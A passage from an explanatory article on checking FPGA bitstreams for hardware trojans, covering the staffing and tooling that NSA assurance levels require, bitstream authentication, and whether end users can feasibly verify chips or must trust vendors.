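Staff cost more than computer time. A second build doubles the machine time, and equivalence checks on small clean designs take only minutes. The NSA asks for separate people for design, testing, network administration and system administration, plus another administrator for the version-control backup. From level 2, it also asks for two cleared people to review each purchased core. Taken literally, this requires at least five people at level 1 and about seven at levels 2 and 3, not counting the outside party that repeats the build. By comparison, three researchers with one PC built the FINN counter trojan.

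A small firm could combine some of these roles, but it would then have to trust whoever holds them. It would probably drop the repeated build last, because that build needs only a second computer, a second person and a separately obtained copy of the tools.

AMD has long offered a free edition of Vivado for its smaller chips, so a second licence can be free. Level 3 calls for copies of the software from two distributors, which is harder to arrange when it comes from the vendor's own website. Firms that sell equivalence checkers usually quote prices privately, so a buyer can't easily budget for one before talking to the seller.

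Suppliers must also cooperate by providing readable source, signed hashes and the right to review a core. The NSA tells programmes to ask the tool vendor for instructions on reproducible builds, and for help when two builds don't match, which is a problem if the vendor is under suspicion.

Defence programmes can turn instead to the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a group of US government laboratories that includes the NSA's. It advises on equivalence checking, helps programmes find tools that read bitstreams, and can tell them whether it has already reviewed a core. According to the NSA, the centre assists programmes of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and its website requires a military identity card. An ordinary buyer can read the guides but has to work without this help.

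#### Protecting the file after the checks

Another of the ten threats is that somebody swaps the bitstream on the finished device. The NSA therefore wants the system to authenticate the bitstream every time the FPGA loads it. At levels 2 and 3, it requires public-key signatures, which a chip can verify without storing a secret. By October 2022, all the major US vendors offered some form of built-in authentication on at least one chip family. Authentication costs little, but it only shows that the file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, so a trojan that was already in the file would pass the check.

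A deployer may have to choose between a chip that lets it inspect the bitstream and one that protects it. Public tools read AMD's 7-series bitstreams far better than those of its newer chips, but the 7-series has the unfixable encryption flaw mentioned earlier. All three guides cite the paper that revealed the flaw, and at levels 2 and 3 the NSA asks for mechanisms with no known vulnerabilities.

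### Are these checks feasible for end users?

Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues conclude that current methods are infeasible for end users, who must trust the vendor. However, Graf Research presents PV-Bit as verification that users carry out themselves, and Siemens sells its equivalence checker to ordinary FPGA design teams.

The two sides mostly discuss different trojans. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues focus on trojans added to the FPGA chip itself before it reached the buyer. They regard encryption, secure start-up and restricted physical access as feasible ways to help protect the bitstream. Their verdict therefore doesn't cover comparing a bitstream with its source.

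The methods they review show why the chip is so much harder to check. One uses a laser to read the state of the chip's transistors, which can reveal dormant logic, but the user has to remove the chip from its board, often open its package, and work with a specialised microscope. Another compares the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a signature calculated from the chip's genuine source code, and needs a laboratory shielded from interference. A method that uses temperature sensors inside the FPGA is closer to what a user could manage, but it learns normal behaviour from the chip under test, so it would treat the heat from a trojan present from the start as normal.

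The NSA's level 3 guide also states that no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee that a chip contains no malicious function, and it refers programmes to the same government centre for advice. An ordinary buyer has no equivalent centre to consult and has to trust the chip's maker.

The sellers' claims about the design loaded onto the chip are more plausible, but both products suit only teams that build their own bitstream. A buyer of a finished bitstream lacks the files that the products compare it with and cannot repeat the build.

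Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues also doubt that buyers can solve the problem through purchasing rules. Security certificates cover a limited scope, and requiring them may leave fewer suppliers to choose from, because a manufacturer with enough market power can refuse to get certified. Few customers have the leverage to make a chip maker change its design process. Probably few could make one share its source code either, so a company that wants twenty DPU boards has to take the core as AMD ships it or choose a different accelerator.
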